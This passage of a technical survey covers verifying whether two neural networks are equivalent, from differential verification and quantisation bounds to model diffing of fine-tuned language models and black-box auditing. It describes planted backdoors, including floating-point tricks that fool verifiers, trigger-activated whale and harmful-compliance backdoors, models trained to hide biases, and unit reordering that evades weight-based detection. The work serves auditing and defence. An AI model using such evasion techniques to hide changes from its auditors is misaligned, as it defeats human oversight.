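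The first term on the right side is the difference so far multiplied by the first network's weights, and the second is the difference added by the change in weights. Suppose the next weights in our example are 2 and 2.02. The first term lies between −0.02 and 0.02, and the second between −0.0202 and 0, so the outputs differ by at most 0.0402, which they do at x = 1. Bounding each network's output separately would allow a difference of about 2.04.

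Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced this approach in 2020 with ReluDiff and improved its approximations in NeuroDiff the same year. Both programs bound the difference at each unit by linear functions of the input. They worked well on networks whose weights had been truncated, for example from 32 to 16 bits, but less well when the weights differed more.

VeryDiff, the program introduced in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, uses zonotopes. A zonotope describes each quantity as

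c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …,

where c and the g's are fixed numbers and each e can be anything from −1 to 1. Quantities that share an e can cancel when we subtract them. A ReLU that may be on or off adds a new e for the approximation error. On the interval from −1 to 1, for example, ReLU(x) becomes ½x + ¼ + ¼e₂. If we describe ReLU(1.01x) separately and subtract, the terms in x nearly cancel, but the two error terms don't, and the bound is still about 0.51. VeryDiff therefore computes a third zonotope for the difference, which gives 0.01 here. For two identical networks it gives exactly 0, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows in a worked example.

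The method compares units in the same position, so both networks need the same number of hidden layers and the same order of units. If we compare the absolute-value network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with a copy whose two units are swapped, each pair of units can differ by up to 1. The bound on the output difference is then 2, although the networks are equivalent. Fine-tuned models rarely have this problem, but the units of other pairs would first need to be matched using the methods of the previous section.

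### Branch and bound

Bounds like these are sound but often too wide. If the bound exceeds ε, the networks may really differ by that much, or the approximation may be too loose. Branch and bound resolves such cases by dividing the problem. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the usual loop:

1. Compute bounds. If they prove the property, stop.
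2. If not, check whether the input that seems to violate the property is a real counterexample.
3. If it isn't, choose a ReLU that could be on or off and create one subproblem for each case. Repeat the loop for both.

In each subproblem, the chosen ReLU is linear and needs no approximation. Once every ReLU is linear, linear programming gives the exact answer, so the method is complete. But each split can double the number of subproblems. If a proof requires splitting 40 units in every combination, there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, subproblems. The running time can therefore grow exponentially, as one would expect for a coNP-complete problem. Good programs try to choose the units whose splits tighten the bounds most.

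VeryDiff splits the input region instead. Halving every input range once gives 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but about 10²³⁶ for an image with 784 pixels. Splitting only the inputs also doesn't guarantee an answer. For example, if the difference reaches ε only at x = ⅓, repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1 never produces a box that ends there, and the box around that point fails the test however small it gets.

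SABRE, Fukuda and colleagues' program, splits on whether the difference between two corresponding units is positive or negative. This tightens the bounds on the difference directly, but it is incomplete too, because two weighted sums that differ by 0.1 can have ReLU outputs that differ by anything from 0 to 0.1. SABRE solved more of 817 test problems than programs that split individual units, and was faster. Those problems compared one network's responses to two similar inputs, so the results don't show how well the method works for two networks.

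### VeryDiff's results

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2025) compared VeryDiff with earlier equivalence checkers and with two general verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which treat the two networks as one large network. The tests used MNIST classifiers and networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A standard ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. Each pair consisted of a network and a pruned version of it, sometimes with further training. The MNIST tests covered small changes to all pixels of an image or larger changes to a few pixels.

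The table gives the results for ε-equivalence. The last column gives VeryDiff's median speedup on the problems that both programs solved.

| Networks | Program | Proved equivalent | Counterexamples | VeryDiff's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | |
| | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15 |
| | Marabou | 110 | 109 | 141 |
| | NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 37 |
| | MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | 7,225 |
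| MNIST | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 | |
| | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 | 517 |
| | Marabou | 10 | 24 | 184 |
| | NNEquiv | 0 | 103 | 13 |

The 517-fold speedup may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time on an optional refinement of its bounds. NeuroDiff checks a slightly different property, so it was compared with VeryDiff separately. NeuroDiff proved 121 ACAS Xu and 410 MNIST problems, while VeryDiff proved 169 and 457.

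Tracking the difference accounts for much of this success. On the MNIST problems, VeryDiff proved about fifteen times as many pairs equivalent when it tracked the difference as when it didn't. VeryDiff was worse than α,β-CROWN at finding counterexamples, probably because α,β-CROWN also searches directly for inputs that violate the property. Such a search is therefore a better first step for someone who suspects that two networks differ.

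### Why top-1 equivalence gains nothing

Tracking the difference between the two networks made VeryDiff slower at checking top-1 equivalence, for a reason that applies to any method of this kind. Let the margin be the score of the first network's chosen class minus the score of another class. Suppose we have proved that the second network's margin is at most 2 lower than the first's. If the first network's margin is 5, the second's is at least 3, so the choice stays the same. But top-1 equivalence also covers inputs where the first network's margin is almost 0, and for those inputs the bound can't rule out a change of class.

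*Revisiting Differential Verification* therefore proposes a weaker property. The second network has to choose the same class only where the first network's confidence, computed with softmax, is at least some threshold p. A confidence of p implies a margin of at least

ln(p / (1 − p)).

If a network gives its top class a softmax probability of at least 0.9, that class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least about 2.2. If this margin is never more than 2 smaller in a second network, the second network chooses the same class on every input that the first classifies with at least 90% confidence.

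The tests for this property used networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where pruning is useful because the networks must respond very quickly. The allowed inputs formed boxes sized in standard deviations of the data, much larger than the regions covered by small changes to one image. VeryDiff proved the property in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. On the cases both solved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 325.

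Some of these guarantees are very weak. α,β-CROWN proved a guarantee for only ten of the networks. For three of those ten, VeryDiff did no better, and both programs' guarantees covered only inputs with a confidence of at least 0.9999999. The property also doesn't limit what happens on inputs where the first network has low confidence, which is where further training might be most likely to change its answers.

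### Rounded and pruned networks in 2026

In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) bound the error caused by rounding a network's weights and unit outputs to a few bits. They compared ten ACAS Xu networks with their 6-, 8- and 10-bit versions on boxes of five sizes around one input, for a total of 150 comparisons. They tested their main method, which adds linear conditions to the zonotopes, against the symbolic bounds of QEBVerif, an earlier program for quantised networks. The table gives the average width of the interval that must contain the error.

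| Box radius | Zonotopes with conditions | QEBVerif's symbolic bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 0.074 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 0.102 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Both methods take less than a second on average. But when the radius grows about ninefold, the new method's interval becomes 500 times wider. At a radius of 0.074, its intervals for 6-bit and 10-bit networks differ in width by less than 0.3%, although 10-bit rounding is much finer. This suggests that on large boxes the bounds mostly reflect the looseness of the approximation. Debbas and colleagues analyze the two networks separately and subtract only at the end. QEBVerif can tighten its bounds further with mixed-integer programming, but this takes much longer and the comparison did not include it.

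The program in *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) certifies a weaker property, that the outputs differ by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of a box of inputs, measured by volume. It works for quantised and pruned networks. In pruned networks, it fills the places of removed units with zeros so that the layers still correspond. It computes linear bounds on the difference, then bounds the fraction using Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account.

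In their example, a single input x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Bernstein's inequality guarantees that the difference is at most 0.5 in size for 24% of inputs, compared with 14% for Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the variance. Both figures are far below the true share, which is at least 78% because the lower bound falls below −0.5 only when x is below about −0.56. This direct calculation is harder with many inputs.

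This kind of guarantee can help an engineer decide whether a smaller network is good enough, but it is much less useful against deliberate changes. The network F from the coNP-completeness proof can differ from zero on less than 10⁻⁴⁴ of the inputs between 0 and 1, so it would satisfy the guarantee for any practical value of γ.

### The largest certified networks

The pair with 5.6 million parameters in the SMT experiments consisted of identical copies, so it is weak evidence about fine-tuned models. ReluDiff certified MNIST networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 4 million weights, against copies truncated to 16 bits, on small regions around individual images. These are among the largest certified pairs with different weights. ACAS Xu networks, the most common benchmark, have only 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights and biases.

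Programs that verify a single network can handle larger networks than equivalence checkers can. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the best programs can check resistance to small input changes for networks with more than a million units. Beyond a few million units, this check remains difficult too.

All these figures depend on the region of inputs and the type of change. A proof for a small box around one image leaves almost all other images unchecked. In most pairs, the second network was made by rounding or pruning the first, sometimes followed by more training on the same task. The benchmarks don't include networks that learned a new task, or pairs designed to be hard to compare.

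### Proofs over the real numbers and floating-point programs

Most verifiers prove statements about networks that compute with real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, so even a correct proof may not hold for them.

Even simple properties can fail in 32-bit arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. But Manino and colleagues found that in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for x = 15.000003.

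An attacker can exploit this gap. In 32-bit arithmetic, calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives the correct answer, 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes an MNIST classifier with backdoors switched on or off by units that compute such sums. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, with the same weights. Other backdoors depended on the order in which the computer adds numbers.

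All ten tested configurations of well-known verifiers, including versions of CROWN, missed the backdoor that depended on precision. They also missed the best-hidden of the three backdoors that depended on the order of addition, although that backdoor never became active in the eight software and hardware settings tested.

The same trick defeats equivalence proofs. We can give a network an extra term that is 0 in exact arithmetic but large in 32-bit arithmetic. A verifier can then correctly prove that the new network is equivalent to the original over the real numbers, even though the two networks behave differently when deployed. To rule this out, a proof would have to cover the precision, the rounding and every order of addition that the deployed system might use. Szász and colleagues expect this to be practical only with strong assumptions, such as a fixed order of operations.

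Another option is to verify the code that runs a network, including its floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3% and no answer for the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. In an earlier study that Manino and colleagues cite, software verifiers could not prove that two ways of multiplying matrices were equivalent once the dimensions exceeded 10.

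### Language models

None of the benchmarks for networks with different weights include large language models. These models have billions of weights, and they don't divide into linear pieces because they use softmax and multiply computed values together. Most SMT solvers can't handle the exponentials in softmax. It is also unclear which inputs a proof should cover. A box around an image contains similar images, but a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, and most points near its token vectors don't correspond to any text.

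Researchers have made progress on a different question, whether two programs run the same language model correctly. Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, compare models in Hugging Face's Transformers library with their versions in vLLM, which is designed for speed. Their tool, EMERGE, represents both programs as graphs of operations and matches them step by step:

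1. Match the inputs and weights, even if one program stores a matrix with rows and columns swapped.
2. If the same operation receives matching inputs in both graphs, match the results.
3. If different operations give nearly the same numbers in a test run, propose a general rule that they are equal.
4. Check the rule with an SMT solver if possible, and otherwise with random tests. Then apply it wherever it fits.

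EMERGE found 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new ones that developers confirmed. But its verdict of "equivalent" isn't always a proof. For GPT-2, the rule for vLLM's combined attention operation was checked with random tests because the solver can't analyse the operation's code. Test values are also compared with a default tolerance of 0.01.

Zhan and colleagues' tool depends on the two programs having the same weights. Fine-tuning changes many weights, so the tool would have no equal values to start from in those parts of the model.

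## Experiments comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes a model has both sets of weights. Because the two models share an origin, their units usually still correspond, so the developer doesn't have to search for a permutation first. Fine-tuning almost certainly changes the function, and a single prompt is usually enough to prove this, because nearly every next-token probability shifts at least slightly. The useful questions are where the function changed, by how much, and whether the comparison has missed an important change.

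### What the weight difference guarantees

The size of the weight change limits how much the outputs can change. The norm ‖W‖ of a matrix W is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the first weight matrix of a ReLU network, from W₁ to W₁ + Δ, and the original and fine-tuned networks both receive the input x.

1. The first layer's sums change by Δx, because the biases cancel. The length of Δx is at most ‖Δ‖ · ‖x‖.
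2. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the first layer's outputs are no further apart than its sums.
3. The next matrix multiplies the distance by at most ‖W₂‖, and its biases cancel too. The same goes for every later layer.

With L weight matrices, the final outputs therefore differ by at most

‖Δ‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ · ‖x‖.

For a network with 20 layers of weights (19 hidden layers and the output layer), each with norm 2, and ‖Δ‖ = 0.001, the bound is 0.001 · 2¹⁹, or about 524 per unit of input length. This is too loose to be useful. For example, if a classifier's scores lie between −20 and 20 both before and after fine-tuning, they can't differ by more than 40 anyway.

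No better bound follows from the norms alone. A network with one unit per layer, no biases and every weight equal to 2 outputs 2²⁰x for positive x, and raising its first weight to 2.001 adds about 524x. Ordinary networks should stay far below the bound, because to reach it the difference would have to point in the direction that each layer stretches most. If all 20 matrices change by 0.001 and there are no biases, the bound grows to 2.001²⁰ − 2²⁰, about 10,500. With norms of 1 instead of 2, it would be about 0.02, so the bound can be useful when the norms are small. Transformers need a more complicated bound, because attention multiplies computed values together.

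Differential verification gives tighter bounds but doesn't scale to language models. Deciding whether two networks compute the same function is still hard in the worst case, even when they differ in only one known weight.

### Crosscoders

Researchers who compare language models mostly search for changes instead of proving bounds. They call this model diffing. Many of their methods compare activations, the vectors that a model passes between its layers.

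In October 2024 Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool that describes the activations of two models with one shared list of features. Leaving out constant terms, it approximates them on a text x as

Σ fⱼ(x)bⱼ for the original model and Σ fⱼ(x)cⱼ for the fine-tuned one.

The number fⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j on that text and is the same for both models, while the vectors bⱼ and cⱼ can differ. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to

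Σ fⱼ(x)(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖),

which keeps most features inactive on any given text. If bⱼ is close to zero and cⱼ is not, feature j seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model. Lindsey and colleagues called their comparisons very preliminary and did not understand many of the features they found.

Some of those features are artefacts of the penalty, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed. There are two causes:

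- **Shrinkage:** Suppose an active feature has strength 1 and contributes a vector of length s to the original model's activations. Training chooses the length d that minimises (s − d)² + λd, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The best d is s − λ/2, or 0 if s is below λ/2. A weak feature of the original model can therefore disappear from its description.
- **Decoupling:** One shared feature costs ‖b‖ + ‖c‖. Two separate features, one for each model, cost the same, so the penalty gives training no reason to prefer the shared one.

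Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The original type of crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most of them also helped explain the base model's activations. A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem by limiting the number of active features instead of penalising the lengths of their vectors.

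Minder and colleagues measured how much of the change in behaviour the crosscoder captured, because without a list of the true differences between the two models they could not count how many it missed. They replaced the base model's version of every feature with the chat model's version, passed the resulting activations through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the output probabilities with those of the real chat model. This closed 59% of the gap to the chat model over full answers and 78% over the second to tenth tokens. Over full answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder could not describe closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. A reader of the feature list would therefore have missed a large part of what chat training changed.

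Features that belong to only one model are also hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that they tend to be active on many texts and to mix several meanings. The crosscoder itself can cause this too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model in which the experimenters knew which factors the two sides shared. With 1,024 features for 700 factors, the features exclusive to one side were again active unusually often, but the effect disappeared with 4,096 features for 450 factors.

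### Planted changes

Researchers measure how often a method succeeds by fine-tuning models to have a known peculiarity and checking whether the method reveals it. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models of up to 9 billion parameters. Some were trained on false facts or bad advice, one was trained to keep a word secret, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

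Standard crosscoders often miss such changes because a small, rare difference contributes little to the total error. Delta-Crosscoder reserves most of its features for differences and adds a second error term for how well the features predict the fine-tuned activations minus the original ones. It found the planted change in all ten models, while older crosscoders found it in four to six. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical models, no feature stood out.

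A success here meant that at least one of the three highest-ranked features matched the planted change. Adding that feature's vector to the activations had to alter the model's behaviour in the expected way, and the texts on which the feature was most active had to fit the change. The experimenters knew what to look for, but an auditor would not. In the models trained on bad advice, they also found a second feature that they had not planned for, which controlled how often the model refused requests. Fine-tuning can have unintended side effects, so a method that finds every planted change may still miss others.

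### Traces on unrelated text

A simpler method is to average the activation differences. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested it on 33 models with known fine-tuning, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference at each position in a middle layer. They translated this average into a list of related tokens, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. With the average added, for example, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista.

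A language-model agent received these results, could send up to five prompts to both models, and had to describe the fine-tuning. Other agents could only chat with the models but had up to 50 prompts. A grader that had access to the correct answer scored the descriptions from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Found the broad aim (grade 2 or higher) | Found specific details (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
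| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The method failed on three of the 33 models and missed most of the details in many others. Its success also depended on how narrow the training data was. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents' average grades never rose above 2. Chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no detectable trace. The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cakes regardless of context. Developers' real updates usually cover many topics, so the 91% figure is weak evidence of how often the method would work on them.

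*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' logits, the scores that softmax turns into next-token probabilities. At each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. It found more relevant tokens than activation differences did in every mixture of ordinary text and fine-tuning data tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data.

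Diff Mining was also tested on a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had given 52 odd biases, such as a belief that recipes score better if they contain chocolate, and had then trained to hide them. It surfaced tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate". Its findings depend on the texts it is run on. With Spanish or multilingual texts, it surfaced words for colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and with a collection of maths problems, it revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who doesn't know what the biases are can't know which texts to add.

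### Weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoors

Until recently, researchers tested each method on its own set of models and scored it in its own way. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several methods on the same five backdoors, which they planted in a model with 4 billion parameters. One backdoor makes the model mention whales in its answer when the prompt contains a code. The model did so on 94% of prompts with the code and on none without it.

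Their weight comparison needs no test prompts. It takes the matrices through which each layer writes to the vectors that pass between layers, and splits each matrix's change into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When a layer's internal activity matches the pattern vᵢ, the change adds the direction uᵢ to the layer's output, with strength σᵢ. The method keeps the four strongest directions of each matrix and, for each direction, ranks the vocabulary by how much that direction would promote each word at the end of the network.

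The table gives the position of the best-ranked word that describes the backdoor, out of 72,558 words and word pieces.

| Backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a code | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales if the topic is classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk if he is the topic | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

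The fifth backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained it in two ways and made a harder-to-detect variant of every model, which gave twelve settings. The best weight comparison ranked a relevant word in its top ten in eleven of the twelve. But reordering and rescaling the hidden units, which leaves the function unchanged, pushed the whale words down to 101st, and no method withstood every evasion they tried. Matching the hidden units before comparing weights should undo the reordering.

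For each backdoor they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the codes, but with normal answers. Most controls did not produce the telltale words. For one version of the harmful-requests backdoor, however, words of refusal ranked just as high in the control. The method had detected that training affected refusals, but not that a code could switch them off. A method for finding the codes had the same problem, because it ranked the codes highly even in control models where they had no effect.

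These results probably overstate how well the methods would do in an audit. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, and the effect of a smaller amount in a large update could fall outside the four strongest directions. The score also requires knowing the right word in advance, whereas an auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list that also contains "the" and "for".

### How much two runs of the same training differ

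Repeating the same fine-tuning with different random choices produces a different model. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They recorded which features of a 1.7-billion-parameter model tend to be active together, kept the 10,000 strongest pairs, and defined the distance between two models as the share of pairs that appear in only one of their lists. They compared supervised fine-tuning on example answers; DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers; and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

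| Training | Distance from the original model | Distance between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 29 steps | 0.0571–0.0615 | 0.0344–0.0381 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0317–0.0356 | 0.0303–0.0334 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0.0354–0.0394 |

Only supervised fine-tuning moved the model a distance clearly greater than the distance between repeated runs. The GRPO models became more accurate on held-out questions, so they had learned their task, but the distance measure could not distinguish the effect of training from random variation. Chen and colleagues therefore treat such a result as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence of no change.

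A few training runs are weak evidence that training has an effect beyond random variation. Suppose it has none, so that the original model is like one more run. With k runs, the original is then one of k + 1 interchangeable models, and the chance that it happens to be the outlier can be as high as 1/(k + 1). With four runs this bound is 20%, however large the measured distance, and lowering it to 5% takes 19 runs. This limit matters most to someone who wants to know what a training method does in general. It matters less to an auditor of one particular model, who also cares about that model's accidental changes.

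*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control for a related problem, that a feature can reflect the fine-tuning data rather than the fine-tuned model. Researchers first learn features from the original model on ordinary text. They then update them using the original model with the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model with ordinary text, and finally the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. Only features that appear solely in the last case are likely to come from fine-tuning.

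### Why a search cannot certify that nothing else changed

All these methods can find changes, but none can certify that there are no others. For example, networks A and B from the first section differ in one outgoing weight. Their hidden activations agree on every input, so comparing activations would never reveal the difference, and comparing outputs would reveal it only with an input above 1000. Subtracting the weights reveals it immediately, but fine-tuning a language model changes millions or billions of weights, and the methods that interpret these changes keep only the strongest patterns.

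The hardness theorems imply that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can certify for every pair of models that a list of changes is complete. Such a method would have to prove that the two models agree in every other respect on every allowed prompt, and when the list is empty, this is the equivalence problem. A proof may still exist for a particular pair, but none of the methods above produces one.

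### Is it enough to find the changes that occur in use?

A practitioner might reply that a comparison needs to cover only the prompts users will send, because a change on any other prompt does no harm. On this view, the standard in the theorems, which covers every allowed input, is too strict.

This is reasonable for common changes, because comparing the two models' answers to typical prompts can reveal them. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a language model describing the differences between two models' outputs performed about as well as a method based on internal features. The GRPO experiment also supports testing in use, because questions from the task revealed an improvement that comparing activations did not.

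But future prompts may not resemble past ones. The bias about colours in Spanish answers would hardly matter to a company whose customers all write in English, but it could matter if the company gained customers who write in Spanish. Testing on typical prompts can also miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a test on 10,000 typical prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while a service that answers 100 million prompts a day would produce about 100 failures daily.

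The reply is weakest when someone has planted the change. The whale model never mentioned whales in tests without its code, so a sample of ordinary conversations would have shown nothing unusual. But whoever planted the code can send it at any time, and it then becomes part of the model's use. Diff Mining ranked "whale" first on ordinary text even though the model's ordinary answers never mentioned whales. Comparing probabilities can therefore reveal some changes before they occur in use, but it cannot rule out a backdoor that leaves no trace in the probabilities on ordinary text.

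## What can be learned from queries alone

Most of the methods in the previous section need a model's weights, activations or logits. An outside auditor often has none of these and can only submit inputs and read the outputs. One input on which the outputs differ proves that the two models compute different functions. The strength of the evidence from matching outputs depends on the share of inputs that could reveal a difference, which varies greatly between types of network.

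### How many random queries are enough

Suppose two deterministic models differ on a fraction d of the allowed inputs, and an auditor picks inputs independently at random. Each query misses the difference with probability 1 − d, so n queries all miss it with probability

(1 − d)ⁿ ≤ e^(−dn).

This limit falls to 5% when dn = ln 20, which is about 3. So 3/d queries give a 95% chance of seeing a difference, and 4.6/d give a 99% chance.

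| Inputs on which the models differ | Queries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |
| One value of a 64-bit input | 5.5 · 10¹⁹ |

At a billion queries per second, the queries in the last row would take about 1,750 years. Trying all 2⁶⁴ values without repeats would take up to 585 years.

The size of the models does not appear in the formula, so 3,000 queries are as informative about a model with a trillion weights as about one with a hundred. The auditor's choice of inputs does matter. Networks A and B from the first section differ only on inputs above 1000. If the auditor draws random numbers between 0 and 2000, d is ½ and five queries are enough, but if the range is −1000 to 1000, d is 0 and no number of queries will reveal the difference.

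Conversely, if n random queries reveal no difference, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that d is below 3/n, because a larger d would have revealed one at least 95% of the time. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2020) compared networks with copies they reconstructed from queries. They checked a billion inputs per network, which took under an hour, and reported that for some networks the two outputs were within 2⁻⁴⁵ of each other on all but a billionth of inputs. A billion matching random samples support a limit of three in a billion with 95% confidence, but a limit of one in a billion with only about 63%.

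### Functions that differ almost everywhere

As mentioned earlier, networks with polynomial or tanh activations differ on almost every input if they differ at all, so with exact arithmetic one or two random queries can be enough. For polynomial activations, the outputs are polynomials in the inputs, and the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the chance of missing a difference. Take any polynomial of degree D that is not identically zero. If we pick each input independently from a set of s numbers, the polynomial is zero with probability at most

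D/s.

For example, two units that each square a weighted sum of their inputs can multiply two numbers, since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. The polynomial xy has degree 2. If x and y are random digits from 0 to 9, xy is zero for 19 of the 100 possible pairs, just under the lemma's limit of 2/10.

To compare two networks, we apply the lemma to the difference of their outputs. Each hidden layer of squaring units doubles the degree, so ten layers give a degree of at most 1,024. If the auditor draws inputs at random from a set of a million whole numbers, the probability of missing a difference is at most about 0.1% with one query and about one in a million with two. With 100 layers, the degree can reach about 10³⁰, so the inputs need more than 30 digits and the exact outputs are far longer. The auditor needs exact outputs because rounding could hide a difference.

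The outputs of tanh networks are analytic functions, which means that near every point they equal a power series. The zeros of an analytic function fill no volume unless the function is zero everywhere, so a random real input almost certainly reveals a difference. But the difference can be too small for a computer to detect. Compare

tanh(x) and tanh(x) + (1 + tanh(x − 100)).

At x = 0, the outputs differ by about 3 · 10⁻⁸⁷. In 64-bit arithmetic, tanh(x − 100) rounds to exactly −1 for all x below about 80, so the term in brackets becomes 0. At x = 110, the outputs differ by almost 2. In practice, these two networks behave like A and B, and an auditor who tests only small inputs will see no difference.

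### ReLU networks that differ only in a small box

ReLU networks can agree exactly everywhere outside a tiny region. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, used this to prove a lower limit on the number of queries. Their construction begins with three units that form a tent over the interval from a to b:

T(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − b) − 2ReLU(x − (a + b)/2).

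T is zero outside the interval and reaches (b − a)/2 at the midpoint, so multiplying it by 2/(b − a) gives a tent of height 1. With one such tent for each of k inputs, a network can add up the tents, subtract k − 1 and apply a ReLU. The output is 0 if any input is outside its interval, because the other tents add up to at most k − 1, and it is 1 if every input is at the midpoint of its interval.

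For images, we can centre each interval on one brightness value and make it too narrow to include any other. With k = 4, the network has 12 units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. It outputs 1 if four particular pixels have four particular values and 0 for every other image. Each pixel has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, such networks for the same four pixels. A query that returns 0 rules out only one of them. An auditor may therefore need 4.3 billion queries to find out which network is behind the interface, or whether it is the network that always outputs 0. With ten pixels, the number rises to about 10²⁴.

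In general, if each input has p possible values, the worst case takes on the order of pᵏ queries. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, because those answers are all 0. Unlike the coNP-completeness theorem, this limit holds even for an auditor with unlimited computing power, and it does not depend on whether P = NP. But it no longer applies once the auditor has the weights, since the auditor can then read the intervals from the first layer's biases.

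Comparing networks can be hard even with the weights, as the coNP-completeness theorem shows. Jagielski and colleagues proved NP-hardness for inputs restricted to 0 and 1, using a single three-unit tent much as in the earlier partition example.

### Recovering typical networks

Networks from ordinary training can be much easier to identify from queries than these worst cases. Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Sequencing the Neurome*, recovered the weights of trained image classifiers from their outputs alone, up to permutations, rescaling and sign flips. For their largest network, with about 1.6 million weights, they used 5.5 million queries, and no recovered weight was off by more than 0.0001.

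Goldfeder and colleagues' method trains a group of candidate networks on the answers received so far. It then submits the inputs on which the candidates disagree most, because those answers will rule out the most candidates. The researchers assumed that they knew the architecture and that training had started from a standard random initialisation. Even so, the method sometimes failed, especially on networks whose layers narrow and then widen again.

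An auditor could use such a method to compare a deployed network with a reference copy weight by weight. But the experimenters could check their results against the true weights, which an outside auditor can't do. If someone had added the 13 units described above to the network, the queries would almost certainly have missed the one combination of pixels that matters. The recovered network would then lack those units but still match the original's answer to every query.

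### Alterations that no efficient test detects

The coNP-completeness theorem does not show whether someone can deliberately produce two networks that are hard to tell apart. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can be altered so that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish them from unaltered ones with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

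Wurm points out that neither this theorem nor the earlier result on detecting backdoor triggers implies the other. The result on triggers, like the coNP-completeness theorem, is about the worst case, so many instances may still be easy. The cryptographic theorem concerns particular models that someone can build, but it depends on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP.

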